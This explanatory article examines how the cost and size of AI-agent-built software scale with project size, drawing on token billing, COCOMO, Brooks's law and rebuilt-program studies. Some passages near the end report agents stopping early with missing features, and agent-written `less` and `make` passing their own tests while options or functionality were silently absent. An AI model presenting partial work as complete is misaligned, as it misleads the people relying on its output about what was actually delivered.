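# Does the size and cost of AI-built software scale predictably from a small project to one ten times larger?

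## What is being predicted and how it is measured

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit code and run tests without a person directing each step. These agents have written programs of a few hundred lines and programs of about a million. People paying for a new program want to know its cost beforehand, but usually the only evidence is a smaller program. For example, they might need to predict the cost of a 100,000-line program from a 10,000-line one that an agent built for $2,000 of model use.

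The simplest prediction is that a project ten times larger will cost ten times as much. An anonymous web tool, *How much would it cost?*, works roughly this way. It starts from a single project, a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, wrote for about $20,000. The tool then prices any other public codebase in proportion to its size, with an adjustment for the programming language. This may turn out to be a decent guess, but it rests on an assumption about how agents work, and testing that assumption requires first looking at what the money buys.

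### One cycle of an agent, and the bill for it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, notes on the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a closing message or a request to use a tool, for instance to show the contents of a file. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these cycles.

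Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or symbols, and providers charge by the token. Because the harness sends the full history with every call, the model reads far more tokens than it writes. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making agents cheaper, traces token use to the number of calls and the amount of history resent with each one. The model's output tokens also become input tokens on the next turn, as Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) point out in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*.

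Prompt caching and compaction reduce costs. With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and charges much less for those tokens when the next prompt begins with the same text. The number of tokens doesn't change. With compaction, the harness replaces the history with a summary when it nears the limit of the model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once. This lets the agent continue working.

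The bill therefore has four parts. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, write it, for Anthropic's standard price structure, as

cost = (uncached input × P) + (cache writes × 1.25 P) + (cache reads × 0.1 P) + (output × Q)

where P is the list price of an input token and Q that of an output token. Uncached input is text that the model processes at full price, cache writes are text that the provider stores for reuse, and cache reads are stored text that the model meets again. Output includes the model's hidden reasoning, for which the customer pays even when the provider does not show it.

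*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports 28 days of work by one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, who used Anthropic's agent Claude Code with the models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The token counts below come from the paper. The dollar column is calculated from those counts, using the list prices ($5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output) and the multipliers above.

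| Type of token | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 0.98 million | $5.00 | $5 |
| Cache writes | 108 million | $6.25 | $675 |
| Cache reads | 15,202 million | $0.50 | $7,601 |
| Output | 20.2 million | $25.00 | $504 |
| Total | 15,331 million | $0.57 (average) | $8,785 |

The average of $0.57 agrees with the one Peng and colleagues report. In a typical request, the model read about 480,000 tokens and wrote about 630. Cache reads have the lowest rate in the table but make up 87% of the bill, while the tokens the model wrote make up 6%.

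Other records show a similar imbalance. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports the agent use behind the study itself. Over eight days, input exceeded output by 437 to 1, and 97.1% of the input came from the cache. But *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measured ChatDev, a system in which several agents work through the stages of a software task by talking to each other, and found that input made up only 53.9% of tokens, with output and reasoning making up the rest. A ratio from one harness is therefore a poor guide to the cost under another, and an estimate for a larger project has to keep the harness fixed or allow for the change.

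### The cost identity

The cost of any finished program breaks down as

cost = lines written × tokens per line × price per token

This is true by definition because the lines and the tokens cancel. It is useful because it separates quantities that change for different reasons. The number of lines depends on how much program the customer wants and how wordy the agent's code is. Tokens per line covers much more than the text of a line, because it divides all the tokens used, including those for reading, testing, repair and abandoned work, by the number of lines that remain at the end.

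Price per token is an average over four rates, so it changes with the share of tokens billed at each rate. Caching cut Peng and colleagues' bill by 88.6%; the same traffic would have cost roughly $77,000 at full input prices. Using fewer tokens does not reliably save money. In paired trials by Weinberger and Hozez, a compression tool removed 38.4% of the tokens in command output before they reached the model, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Command output was already a small part of the cost, and an agent that misses something it needs can take extra turns to look for it, each of which resends the history.

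The identity describes a project that reaches its end. Some do not, and the customer pays for those too, so any cost estimate needs the probability of finishing beside it. Weinberger and Hozez use a measure that joins the two: the total spent on all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of successes. Take the $2,000 program and suppose that four attempts in five succeed. Each finished program then costs $2,500. If an attempt at the larger program costs $20,000 and one in five succeeds, a finished program costs $100,000, which is 40 times as much although each attempt costs only ten times as much. (The example assumes that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. The recorded cost of an unfinished run is in any case only a lower bound on what finishing would have cost.)

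### The scaling exponent

Cost can be modeled as proportional to size raised to a power, called the scaling exponent. An exponent of 1 means that cost grows in direct proportion to size, and an exponent above 1 means that each added line costs more than the one before.

| Scaling exponent | Cost multiplier for tenfold size | A $2,000 project becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 1.2 | 16 | $32,000 |
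| 1.5 | 32 | $63,000 |
| 2 | 100 | $200,000 |

Dividing the logarithm of two finished projects' cost ratio by the logarithm of their size ratio gives the exponent of a power law relating cost to size. Two projects can't show that the power law holds, because a power law can be fitted to any two points.

Size itself needs more care at this point, because the number of lines an agent will write is unknown before it starts. What a customer can specify is behaviour. One way to put a number on that is the reference size, the line count of an existing human-written program with the required behaviour. Growth in cost then has two links. Suppose that the lines written grow as the reference size to the power a, and that tokens per line grow as the lines written to the power b. Total tokens are lines times tokens per line, so they grow as lines to the power 1 + b, and therefore as

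total tokens ∝ (reference size)^(a(1 + b))

The exponents multiply, so two modest ones can produce a large increase in total tokens. With invented values of a = 1.1 and b = 0.3, a tenfold larger specification leads to 12.6 times as many lines, each line takes 2.1 times as many tokens, and the token total is 27 times the original. A forecast that assumed tokens grow in proportion to the specification would be too low by a factor of almost three. The exponent for money will differ from the one for tokens if the average price per token changes as runs get longer.

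The exponent b may also look small, or even negative, among small projects and be larger among bigger ones. Weinberger and Hozez found that the harness's standing instructions and tool descriptions accounted for 74.7% of cost in their tasks, which took about 4.5 turns on average. Every call includes that overhead, whether the codebase has 500 lines or 500,000. When the overhead makes up most of the cost, growth in the part that depends on the codebase is hard to see, and an exponent fitted to small projects would probably be too low.

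### What counts as a line

Everything above depends on a line count, and a line count depends on rules. Here is a small invented file:

```
# Prices for the shop page.
# All amounts are in cents.

TAX = 0.2

def total(prices):
    # Add tax to the sum.
    subtotal = sum(prices)

    return round(subtotal * (1 + TAX))

def test_total():
    assert total([100, 200]) == 360
```

| Rule | Lines |
|---|---|
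| All physical lines | 13 |
| Without blank lines | 9 |
| Without blanks and comments | 6 |
| Without blanks, comments and tests | 4 |

A programmer could also merge the subtotal into the next line, reducing the last count to three without changing what the program does. Counting tools such as *Sloc Cloc and Code (scc)* report code, comment, blank and physical lines separately. The user still has to decide whether to count tests, documentation and files that other programs generated.

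The developer and agent at Pegatron inserted 129,556 lines over the 28 days. After deletions, the codebase had grown by 90,718 lines. Insertions excluding documentation and dependency lists came to 75,738 lines. Depending on which count is used, the same work cost 7, 10 or 12 cents a line and took between 118,000 and 202,000 tokens a line. The choice of count can also reverse a comparison. Peng and colleagues followed the same developer for a second 28 days with a different model and harness. The first period had far more total insertions than the second (129,556 lines to 93,281) but slightly fewer lines of code (75,738 to 80,258). More than a third of the first period's insertions were specification documents.

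A counting rule that inflates every project's size by the same factor does not change the scaling exponent, because the factor cancels when one size is divided by the other. If the inflation varies with project size, the exponent changes. For example, suppose a small program has 8,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of tests, and a large one has 80,000 lines of code and 120,000 lines of tests. The large program has ten times as much code but twenty times as many lines in total. Anyone who reports that one project is "tenfold larger" than another therefore has to say which lines they counted.

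Public claims about how much code AI writes are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's leadership has said Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the share of lines merged into production at over 80%. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes the 90% claim because it includes code most people would not have in mind when they talk about an engineer's output.

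### Why neither lines nor tokens measure what a program is worth

Counting lines of code penalises concise languages and rewards padding, and programmers have complained about it for decades. Coding agents make the complaint more pressing. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent guessed at a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

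METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined the eightfold figure in a note that July. If coding previously took half of an engineer's time, a standard economic production formula converts eight times the code into about 2.8 times the overall productivity, before any discount for quality. METR lists reasons for a discount: AI-written code may take more than twice as many lines to do the same thing, and some of it may be barely useful.

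Despite these problems, lines of code still have some use as a measure of size. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that people kept using the count despite criticism because program size correlates with effort closely enough to support cost models. Lines also matter for agents because they are the text an agent must search, reread and avoid breaking, even when some of them are worth little. People already price codebases on this basis. Ben Boyter has added to scc, his code counter, an estimate of the cost of regenerating a codebase with a model, which he describes as a rough figure that leaves out many factors.

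Token use records work done but is a poor measure of output, at least when output is counted in commits (saved sets of changes to the code). Agarwal and colleagues matched five weeks of metered agent use to the commits of 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. In a week when an engineer used twice their normal number of tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. Up to two fifths of all spending did not vary with the week's commits. Part of the explanation is that people also use coding agents for other work. In 89% of the survey's evaluations of such agents, technical staff reported at least one use besides coding, such as data analysis, research or planning.

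These are associations in one company over a short period, and commits are a crude measure of output. Dividing a team's total token use by its line count may overstate the tokens needed per line, because the total may include a lot of work that was never going to produce lines. Agarwal and colleagues found that a week with twice the commits used about 20% more tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.26. This describes busy and quiet weeks on established codebases, so it isn't evidence that larger projects cost proportionally less. The cost of building a program ten times larger is better measured with an agent working alone towards a fixed specification.

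### What "predictable" can mean

Cost can be predictable on average even when it is unpredictable in each case. The JetBrains data show this on a small scale. Rankings of engineers by token use in two single weeks agreed only loosely, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, while totals over five weeks ranked them consistently, with an estimated reliability of 0.87. A company that commissions hundreds of programs needs the average to be right and can tolerate individual errors that cancel out, so a good scaling exponent may be enough.

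Someone who commissions a single program is exposed to the full variation in cost between runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents running eight models, all released in 2025, on 500 real software problems, with four runs per model on each problem. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human ratings of difficulty correlated only weakly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32). The models' forecasts of their own token use had a correlation of 0.39 at best with the actual figures, and every model's forecasts were too low.

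These were single repairs to existing code, so it is unclear how much the cost of a long build would vary. If a project consists of many such steps with independent costs, expensive and cheap steps partly offset each other, and the total varies less, relative to its size, than the cost of each step. But if a poor early design decision makes every later step more expensive, the costs do not offset each other in this way, and two attempts at the same large program could differ widely in cost.

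Prediction is hardest beyond the sizes that anyone has observed. A curve can fit every program between 1,000 and 10,000 lines and fail at 100,000 because something changes in between. The context window is an obvious candidate. A source line is perhaps ten tokens, so a 10,000-line program takes up about 100,000 tokens and fits easily into the one-million-token window of Claude Opus 4.8. A 100,000-line program would fill that window, leaving no room for instructions, test results or the agent's own history. The agent would have to work from parts and summaries, and data from projects that never came near the limit don't include the cost of working that way.

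## How cost grows with size when people write the software

Software managers were predicting the cost of large programs from that of smaller ones decades before coding agents existed. They usually measured cost in person-months (one person's work for a month) and size in thousands of lines of code (KLOC). Their results give a baseline for judging whether agents' costs rise unusually fast with size.

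### Boehm's formula

The best-known cost formula belongs to the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Without its adjustments for individual projects, it is

effort = a × KLOC^b

where a sets the general level of productivity and b is the scaling exponent. Effort per line therefore grows as size to the power b − 1. (COCOMO's b corresponds to 1 + b in the formula for agents' tokens, where b described only the tokens per line.)

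Boehm sorted projects into three classes. Organic projects are familiar work with loose requirements, embedded projects are unfamiliar work under tight constraints, and semidetached projects fall in between. The exponents below come from the *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (version 1.4, University of Southern California), which describes a successor to Boehm's model. The other columns are calculated from them.

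| Class | Exponent b | Effort for tenfold size | Rise in effort per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 1.05 | 11 times | 12% |
| Semidetached | 1.12 | 13 times | 32% |
| Embedded | 1.20 | 16 times | 58% |

If a 10,000-line program took 30 person-months, one of 100,000 lines would take about 337, 395 or 475, depending on the class. Multiplying by ten would give 300, which by these figures is too low, but by less than a factor of two.

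### An exponent that depends on the project

COCOMO II replaced the three classes with a formula for the exponent. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives it as

effort = 2.94 × KLOC^E × (effort multipliers)

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

The effort multipliers, such as required reliability and staff skill, change cost by the same proportion at every size. The scale factors have a larger effect as a project grows. An estimator rates the project on each scale factor, from very low to extra high, and looks up the matching value. The Center calibrated these values, along with the constants 2.94 and 0.91, on 161 projects.

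| Scale factor | Very low | Nominal | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the product | 6.20 | 3.72 | 0 |
| Flexibility of the requirements | 5.07 | 3.04 | 0 |
| Design and risks settled early | 7.07 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Cohesion of the team and its customers | 5.48 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Maturity of the organisation's methods | 7.80 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Exponent E | 1.226 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Effort for tenfold size | 17 times | 13 times | 8 times |

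For a 10,000-line project, the formula gives 24 person-months with the best ratings and 49 with the worst. At 100,000 lines, it gives 194 and 832. The worst-rated project takes about twice as much effort as the best-rated one at the smaller size and more than four times as much at the larger, so a team that has only built small programs may not know which exponent applies to it.

The lower end of the range also changed between versions of the model. It was 1.01 in version 1.4, so even a project with perfect ratings cost slightly more per line as it grew. With 0.91, the best-rated projects get cheaper per line as they grow, although the Center says such economies are generally difficult to achieve.

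### Why more people cost more than their own time

The Center attributes exponents above 1 mainly to two kinds of overhead: communication between people and the integration of parts into a large system. The communication argument goes back to Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he pointed out that if everyone on a project has to coordinate separately with everyone else, n people form

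n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Two people form one pair, three form three, four form six and ten form 45.

In the Center's example of an average large project, with an exponent of 1.15, COCOMO II's formulas for effort and schedule give 587 person-months for a program of 100,000 lines, or about 20 people for 30 months. For 10,000 lines, the same formulas give 42 person-months, or about three people for a year. The larger program takes 14 times as much effort, but its team has about 63 times as many pairs of people, 190 instead of 3. Most pairs on a large project presumably have little to discuss, because managers divide the work so that they don't need to. The pair formula is therefore better read as an upper limit on coordination than as a forecast of cost.

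Brooks used the argument to criticize the man-month as a unit. Multiplying people by months implies that one can replace the other, which is true only of work that people can divide without talking to each other. New workers also have to learn the technology, the project's goals and the plan, so the total training effort grows with each person added. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law.

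Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes the start of an example in which three people share a task of 12 person-months. Suppose they have done only a quarter of the work after two of the four planned months. Nine person-months remain, so the three will finish at the end of month five, a month late. If the manager adds two people and one of the original three spends month three training them, only two people make progress that month, and seven person-months remain. Five people could do that in 1.4 months and finish a little sooner than the original three would have. But if dividing up the task again and coordinating five people adds three person-months of work, they also finish at the end of month five, and the project uses 21 person-months instead of 15. Whether Brooks's law holds therefore depends on how much work the extra coordination adds.

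Brooks also estimated that a "programming systems product" takes about nine times the effort of its component programs written separately for private use, according to his summary of his book's claims, which Ballew (2021) reproduces in *The Mythical Man-Month*, an online review of the book. Turning private programs into a product multiplies the effort by three, and designing, integrating and testing the components as one system multiplies it by three again. These are a practitioner's round numbers, but if they are even roughly right, a forecast based on a small standalone program could miss a threefold jump in cost that no scaling exponent includes.

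### Whether large projects cost more per line at all

Many datasets give different exponents from Boehm's. Claude Walston and Charles Felix fitted the same kind of formula to IBM projects and got an exponent of 0.91, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *COCOMO* page. With that exponent, a program ten times larger takes only about eight times the effort. Researchers have been fitting such formulas to new data for some 40 years, so often that The Shape of Code's *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) calls it a rite of passage in the field.

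*Scale Economies in New Software Development* (Banker and Kemerer, 1989) tried to reconcile the two views by proposing that productivity rises with project size up to a "most productive scale size" and falls beyond it. This is plausible because even a small project has to pay for tools, standards and administrative reports, and a somewhat larger one spreads those fixed costs over more lines of code. If the proposal is right, no single exponent describes all sizes, and one fitted to small projects would be too low for large ones. Fixed overhead creates the same risk with agents.

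Maintenance may scale differently from new development. Banker, Slaughter and colleagues studied maintenance projects at one organisation and found significant economies of scale. The most productive project size was larger than 90% of the projects in the sample, and they suggested that the organisation could save effort by grouping small modifications into larger releases. This finding is about the size of a change to existing software, so it is compatible with a rising cost per line for building a larger program.

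*The question of scale economies in software* (Kitchenham, 2002) asked in its subtitle why researchers could not agree on whether larger software projects take more or less effort per unit of size. *Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development* (Comstock, Jiang and Davies, 2011) still found no consensus. The most useful answer is probably in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models* (Jørgensen and Kitchenham, 2012), which cites a survey of twelve studies. The exponents relating effort to size ranged from 0.66 to 1.49, and eight of the twelve were below 1. For a project ten times larger, that range implies about 5 to 31 times the effort.

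They argue that much of the disagreement comes from the method. Researchers normally fit effort to size, but they could equally fit size to effort and invert the result. If effort followed exactly from size, both routes would give the same exponent. Real records contain errors, and random error in the sizes pulls the first exponent down while random error in the efforts pushes the inverted one up. The two are related by

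(exponent from fitting effort to size) / (exponent from the inverted fit) = r²

where r is the correlation between the logarithms of effort and size.

Jørgensen and Kitchenham simulated 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size (an exponent of 1), then added random errors of about 10% to both. The correlation between the two was 0.8. The usual fit gave an exponent of 0.80, which looks like a strong economy of scale, and the inverted fit gave 1.25, which looks like a strong diseconomy. In ten real datasets, whenever a result differed significantly from proportional growth, the usual fit showed an economy of scale and the inverted fit showed a diseconomy.

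Other choices also changed the exponent. In one real dataset, it fell from 0.94 to 0.71 when the model included each project's length in calendar time. In the simulated data, leaving out the quarter of projects with the least effort lowered the exponent from about 0.8 to 0.55. Leaving out the most expensive projects also lowers it. Records of AI agents' work have the same weakness if they omit runs that someone stopped for becoming too expensive.

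Jørgensen and Kitchenham conclude that researchers should stop inferring economies or diseconomies of scale from these exponents, but they do not claim that cost is proportional to size. Errors distort the exponent less when the projects differ greatly in size. The simulated projects varied only by a factor of two. Had their sizes been spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a factor of ten, the same 10% errors would have lowered the exponent only from 1 to about 0.98. However, a wide range of sizes does not correct for missing variables or missing projects.

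### How far the estimates missed

Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested COCOMO and three other cost models on 15 finished projects from one consulting firm. The projects averaged about 200,000 lines, mostly in the business language COBOL. He measured error as the gap between estimated and actual effort, divided by actual effort. Without adjustment to the firm's own data, the models had average errors from 85% to 772%, many of them between 500% and 600%. An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so average errors above 100% must come from overestimates. The errors were this large even though the models that needed line counts used the actual counts from the finished projects.

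Calibrating the models to the firm's projects greatly improved their estimates. The best model then explained 88% of the variation in effort, although Kemerer measured this on the same 15 projects he used for calibration, which inflates the figure. Much of the original error came from the constant a in Boehm's formula, which sets the general level of cost. When a team forecasts from its own smaller project, a cancels out and only the exponent and the size remain uncertain.

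Before work starts, uncertainty about size is often a bigger problem than the choice of exponent. According to the University of Southern California's manual, people in the very early stages may not know what they are building to better than a factor of four. For the earliest estimates, the manual's suggested range is from half to double the central figure. That range covers roughly one standard deviation, so a fair share of projects should fall outside it. Using Boehm's highest exponent instead of his lowest changes the forecast for a project ten times larger by a factor of only 1.4.

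In practice, organisations tended to underestimate the cost and duration of software projects. *Software cost estimation* (1992) reports a field study by Eindhoven University of Technology covering 598 Dutch organisations. About 80% of their projects exceeded their budgets and schedules, and the mean overrun was 50%. More than a third of the organisations made no estimates at all, and half recorded no data on ongoing projects, so they would have had little data for calibrating a model.

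### Which causes agents could share

Some of these costs come from employing people. Nobody has to recruit an agent, and one agent working alone needs no meetings. A new copy of a model has the same general skills as the last one, so it needs no training in the programming language or the tools. It still has to learn the codebase and the plan, which Brooks counted as part of training, so the training cost may shrink without disappearing. Several agents working in parallel would need some way to coordinate.

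The costs of interfaces, integration and testing depend on the program, no matter who writes it. If every module could affect every other, Brooks's formula for people would also apply to modules, so 10 modules would have 45 possible connections and 100 would have 4,950. Good design keeps the real number much lower by letting each module depend on only a few others. Someone still has to design those connections, keep the two sides of each one consistent and test the modules together.

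COCOMO II can be used to estimate roughly how much the human causes matter. For a project with nominal ratings, raising team cohesion to its best value lowers the exponent from 1.10 to 1.07. A project ten times larger then takes 11.7 times the effort instead of 12.6, so most of the diseconomy of scale remains. But the rating measures how well people work together, not how many there are, so having no team at all could save more.

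The effects of more people and more interfaces on cost are hard to separate in records of human projects, because larger programs tended to have both. Jørgensen and Kitchenham suggested controlled experiments with fixed software sizes, but noted that such experiments may not reach the size of large projects. Agents make these experiments more practical, because a researcher can give one agent specifications of very different sizes and repeat each run. The team size then stays at one while the program grows.

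## How much code agents write as the required program grows

In the earlier notation, the number of lines an agent writes grows as the reference size to the power a. Estimating a requires programs of very different sizes, each with a human version and an agent version.

### Ten Linux utilities rebuilt from their manuals

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) compares ten standard Linux programs with versions that Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote in C. The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether AI-written programs fail more often than the originals, and published the line counts as background.

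The agents worked from each program's documentation. They could not read the original's source code or run the original program. The work went through five stages:

1. An agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and wrote tests for them, adding the original project's public tests where these existed.
2. An agent designed the program, and another agent criticised the design until it had no more objections.
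3. An agent wrote the code one checklist item at a time, running the tests and fixing what failed.
4. An agent that had not written the code compared the program with the manual and sent it back for repair if anything was missing or wrong.
5. Another agent looked for security defects and also sent the program back for repair.

The larger programs went through the last two stages many times. Where a manual was ambiguous, a person decided what the program should do, sometimes after running the original on the same input. The original source code may have been in Opus 4.8's training data, although the researchers noticed no particular similarity between the two versions.

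A package's source folder often contains code that a given program never uses, so Shafique and colleagues counted only the code that reached the executable. They compiled each program so that the linker, the tool that joins the compiled parts, could discard every unused function and global variable. They traced what remained back to its source lines, formatted the code consistently and left out blank lines and comments. Their count also excludes type and macro definitions, the standard C library and dynamically linked libraries.

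The table gives the resulting counts in order of the original's size. The last three columns are calculated from them.

| Program | What it does | Human lines | Agent lines | Agent ÷ human | log₁₀ human | log₁₀ agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strings | Finds text in binary files | 991 | 889 | 0.90 | 2.996 | 2.949 |
| cat | Prints files | 1,583 | 439 | 0.28 | 3.199 | 2.642 |
| tac | Prints files with the lines reversed | 2,140 | 412 | 0.19 | 3.330 | 2.615 |
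| dc | Calculator | 2,809 | 2,572 | 0.92 | 3.449 | 3.410 |
| ptx | Makes word indexes | 3,123 | 1,582 | 0.51 | 3.495 | 3.199 |
| grep | Searches text | 8,089 | 4,428 | 0.55 | 3.908 | 3.646 |
| tnftp | Transfers files | 9,752 | 9,026 | 0.93 | 3.989 | 3.956 |
| dash | Runs commands and scripts | 10,416 | 12,662 | 1.22 | 4.018 | 4.103 |
| make | Builds software from source | 15,158 | 14,378 | 0.95 | 4.181 | 4.158 |
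| less | Displays text page by page | 17,517 | 19,582 | 1.12 | 4.243 | 4.292 |

The agent versions total 65,970 lines, 8% fewer than the 71,578 in the human-written originals. Most of the difference comes from small programs. For the five originals under 4,000 lines, the agent versions total 55% as many lines as the originals, compared with 99% for the five above 8,000 lines.

### Fitting the exponent

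A forecast of how much code the agent will write for a program about ten times as long depends heavily on the starting program. The original `make` is about ten times as long as the original `cat`, but the agent's `make` is 33 times as long as its `cat`. The original `tnftp` is also about ten times as long as the original `strings`, but the agent's `tnftp` is only ten times as long as its `strings`.

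Fitting a line to all ten programs averages over such differences. The fit below is calculated from the table, as the study itself reports no exponent. Let x be the logarithm of a program's human line count and y the logarithm of its agent line count. A power law then becomes a straight line with slope a, and the least-squares slope is

a = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 2.328 / 1.738 = 1.34

where x̄ = 3.681 and ȳ = 3.497 are the averages. The line passes through the averages, which fixes its constant at 3.497 − 1.339 × 3.681 = −1.432, so

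agent lines ≈ 0.037 × (human lines)^1.34

The squared vertical distances from the line add up to 0.455. With ten programs and two fitted quantities, the standard error of the slope is

√((0.455 / 8) / 1.738) = 0.18

A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.92 to 1.76. The central estimate implies that a program with ten times the reference size takes 22 times as many agent-written lines, with a range of 8 to 57 times. Ten programs are too few to rule out growth in direct proportion.

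The fit treats the human counts as exact. Jørgensen and Kitchenham's check on that assumption is to fit in the opposite direction and invert the result, which gives an exponent of 1.53. If the human counts contain random error, the true exponent would therefore be above 1.34.

### How far the smallest programs drive the result

Errors in the human counts may not be random, however. The originals of cat, tac and ptx all come from GNU coreutils, whose programs share helper code. The linker keeps any shared function that a program calls, so the function counts towards that program's size even if developers wrote it to serve many others too. The agent implemented tac's documented behaviour in 412 lines, compared with 2,140 in the original. If much of the original is general-purpose helper code, its line count overstates how much behaviour tac requires. Overstating the size of small programs makes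 the agent's code appear to grow faster than it does.

Refitting the line with different programs shows how much this could matter. The row that removes 1,000 lines uses an invented figure for the shared code.

| Programs in the fit | Exponent | Standard error | Agent lines for tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.34 | 0.18 | 22 times |
| Without strings | 1.57 | 0.17 | 37 times |
| All ten, with 1,000 lines removed from the originals of cat, tac and ptx | 1.14 | 0.09 | 14 times |
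| Without cat and tac | 1.10 | 0.12 | 13 times |
| Without cat, tac and ptx | 1.05 | 0.11 | 11 times |

Two of the smallest programs therefore account for most of the apparent excess over proportional growth, while strings, the smallest, has the opposite effect. Choosing which programs to drop after seeing the result is risky, because it can produce a preferred slope from almost any ten points. But there is a specific reason to doubt the coreutils counts and no equally clear reason to doubt the strings count, so an exponent of about 1.1 is probably the better guess for programs between 1,000 and 18,000 lines.

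The choice of fit matters more outside that range. For an original program of 100,000 lines, the fit to all ten programs predicts about 183,000 agent-written lines, while the fit without cat and tac predicts about 112,000. Both predictions are extrapolations to nearly six times the size of the largest program in the data.

### Agents' programs in ProgramBench

In a larger set of rebuilt programs, the amount of code agents write seems to grow less than proportionally with the size of the original. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a compiled program and its documentation and asked for new source code with the same behaviour. The agents could run the original but not read it, had no internet access and could use any programming language. Yang and colleagues then checked the new programs with tests the agents had never seen. The 200 originals range from 212 to 2.7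 million lines.

No agent reproduced any program completely. To compare code of roughly similar function, the researchers kept the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of their tests. These runs cover 88 programs and nine models. The agents' solutions had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 85% of the solutions were shorter than the program they copied.

The agents also organised their code differently. The median solution had three files where the original had 15, and two thirds of solutions had a shallower folder structure. The agents wrote far fewer functions, each somewhat longer:

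| Model | Functions, original | Functions, agent | Lines per function, original | Lines per function, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

These are medians over the runs that passed at least 75% of tests, so each model has a different set of originals. The solutions are short because they have few functions, not because the functions are compact.

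The agent wrote more code than the original in 15% of runs, and Yang and colleagues note that this typically happened on smaller programs. The agents' code therefore appears to shrink relative to the original as programs grow, which implies an exponent below 1. The Wisconsin data show the opposite trend.

Differences in programming language may explain part of the disagreement. The Wisconsin agents had to write C, like the original programmers. In ProgramBench, nearly all the original programs are in Rust, Go, C or C++, but agents chose Python in 36% of runs. Python often needs fewer lines for the same job, but this would lower the exponent only if agents chose Python more often for large programs than for small ones.

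The methods of counting lines also differ. Yang and colleagues measured the original programs by counting the lines in every file with a recognised code extension. If the comparison with agents' solutions uses the same rule, the totals for the originals may include tests and unused code that the Wisconsin method would have removed. Large, old projects may have accumulated more of both.

### Why a short program may be an incomplete one

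The most important difference between the two groups of agents is probably when they stopped. The Wisconsin researchers sent programs back for repair until the auditors were satisfied, and tested some of them by hand. In ProgramBench, the agent decided when to stop, and in 98.1% of runs it did so before reaching the time or step limit. Some agents hardly revised their code. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file.

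An agent that stops early leaves features out, and missing features need no code. Suppose a complete version always takes as many lines as the original, but an agent implements 90% of a 1,000-line program and only half of a 10,000-line one. It writes 900 lines for the small program and 5,000 for the large one. The fitted exponent is then 0.74, although finishing both programs would have taken lines in exact proportion to their size. (The percentages are invented.)

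Requiring a solution to pass 75% of its tests reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Up to a quarter of the tests can still fail, and Yang and colleagues caution that the share of tests passed does not reliably track the share of functionality that works. Tests can also miss parts of the original program. In a sample of 100 programs, running the tests on the original executed 79.7% of its lines on average. For the video tool FFmpeg, the figure was about 47%. An agent could leave out what the code that the tests don't run does, and still pass every test.

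The filter also favours small programs. The original programs for the 207 runs had a median of 3,068 lines, compared with 8,635 for the whole benchmark. We can therefore infer little from these data about how many lines a complete large program would take.

The Wisconsin programs had the same problem before people looked more closely. The agent's version of `less` passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests, even though it accepted and stored eleven command-line options that it never used. Code that only reads an option is usually much shorter than code that implements it. The agent's version of `make` passed every test the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers then tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and adding what was missing took about another week.

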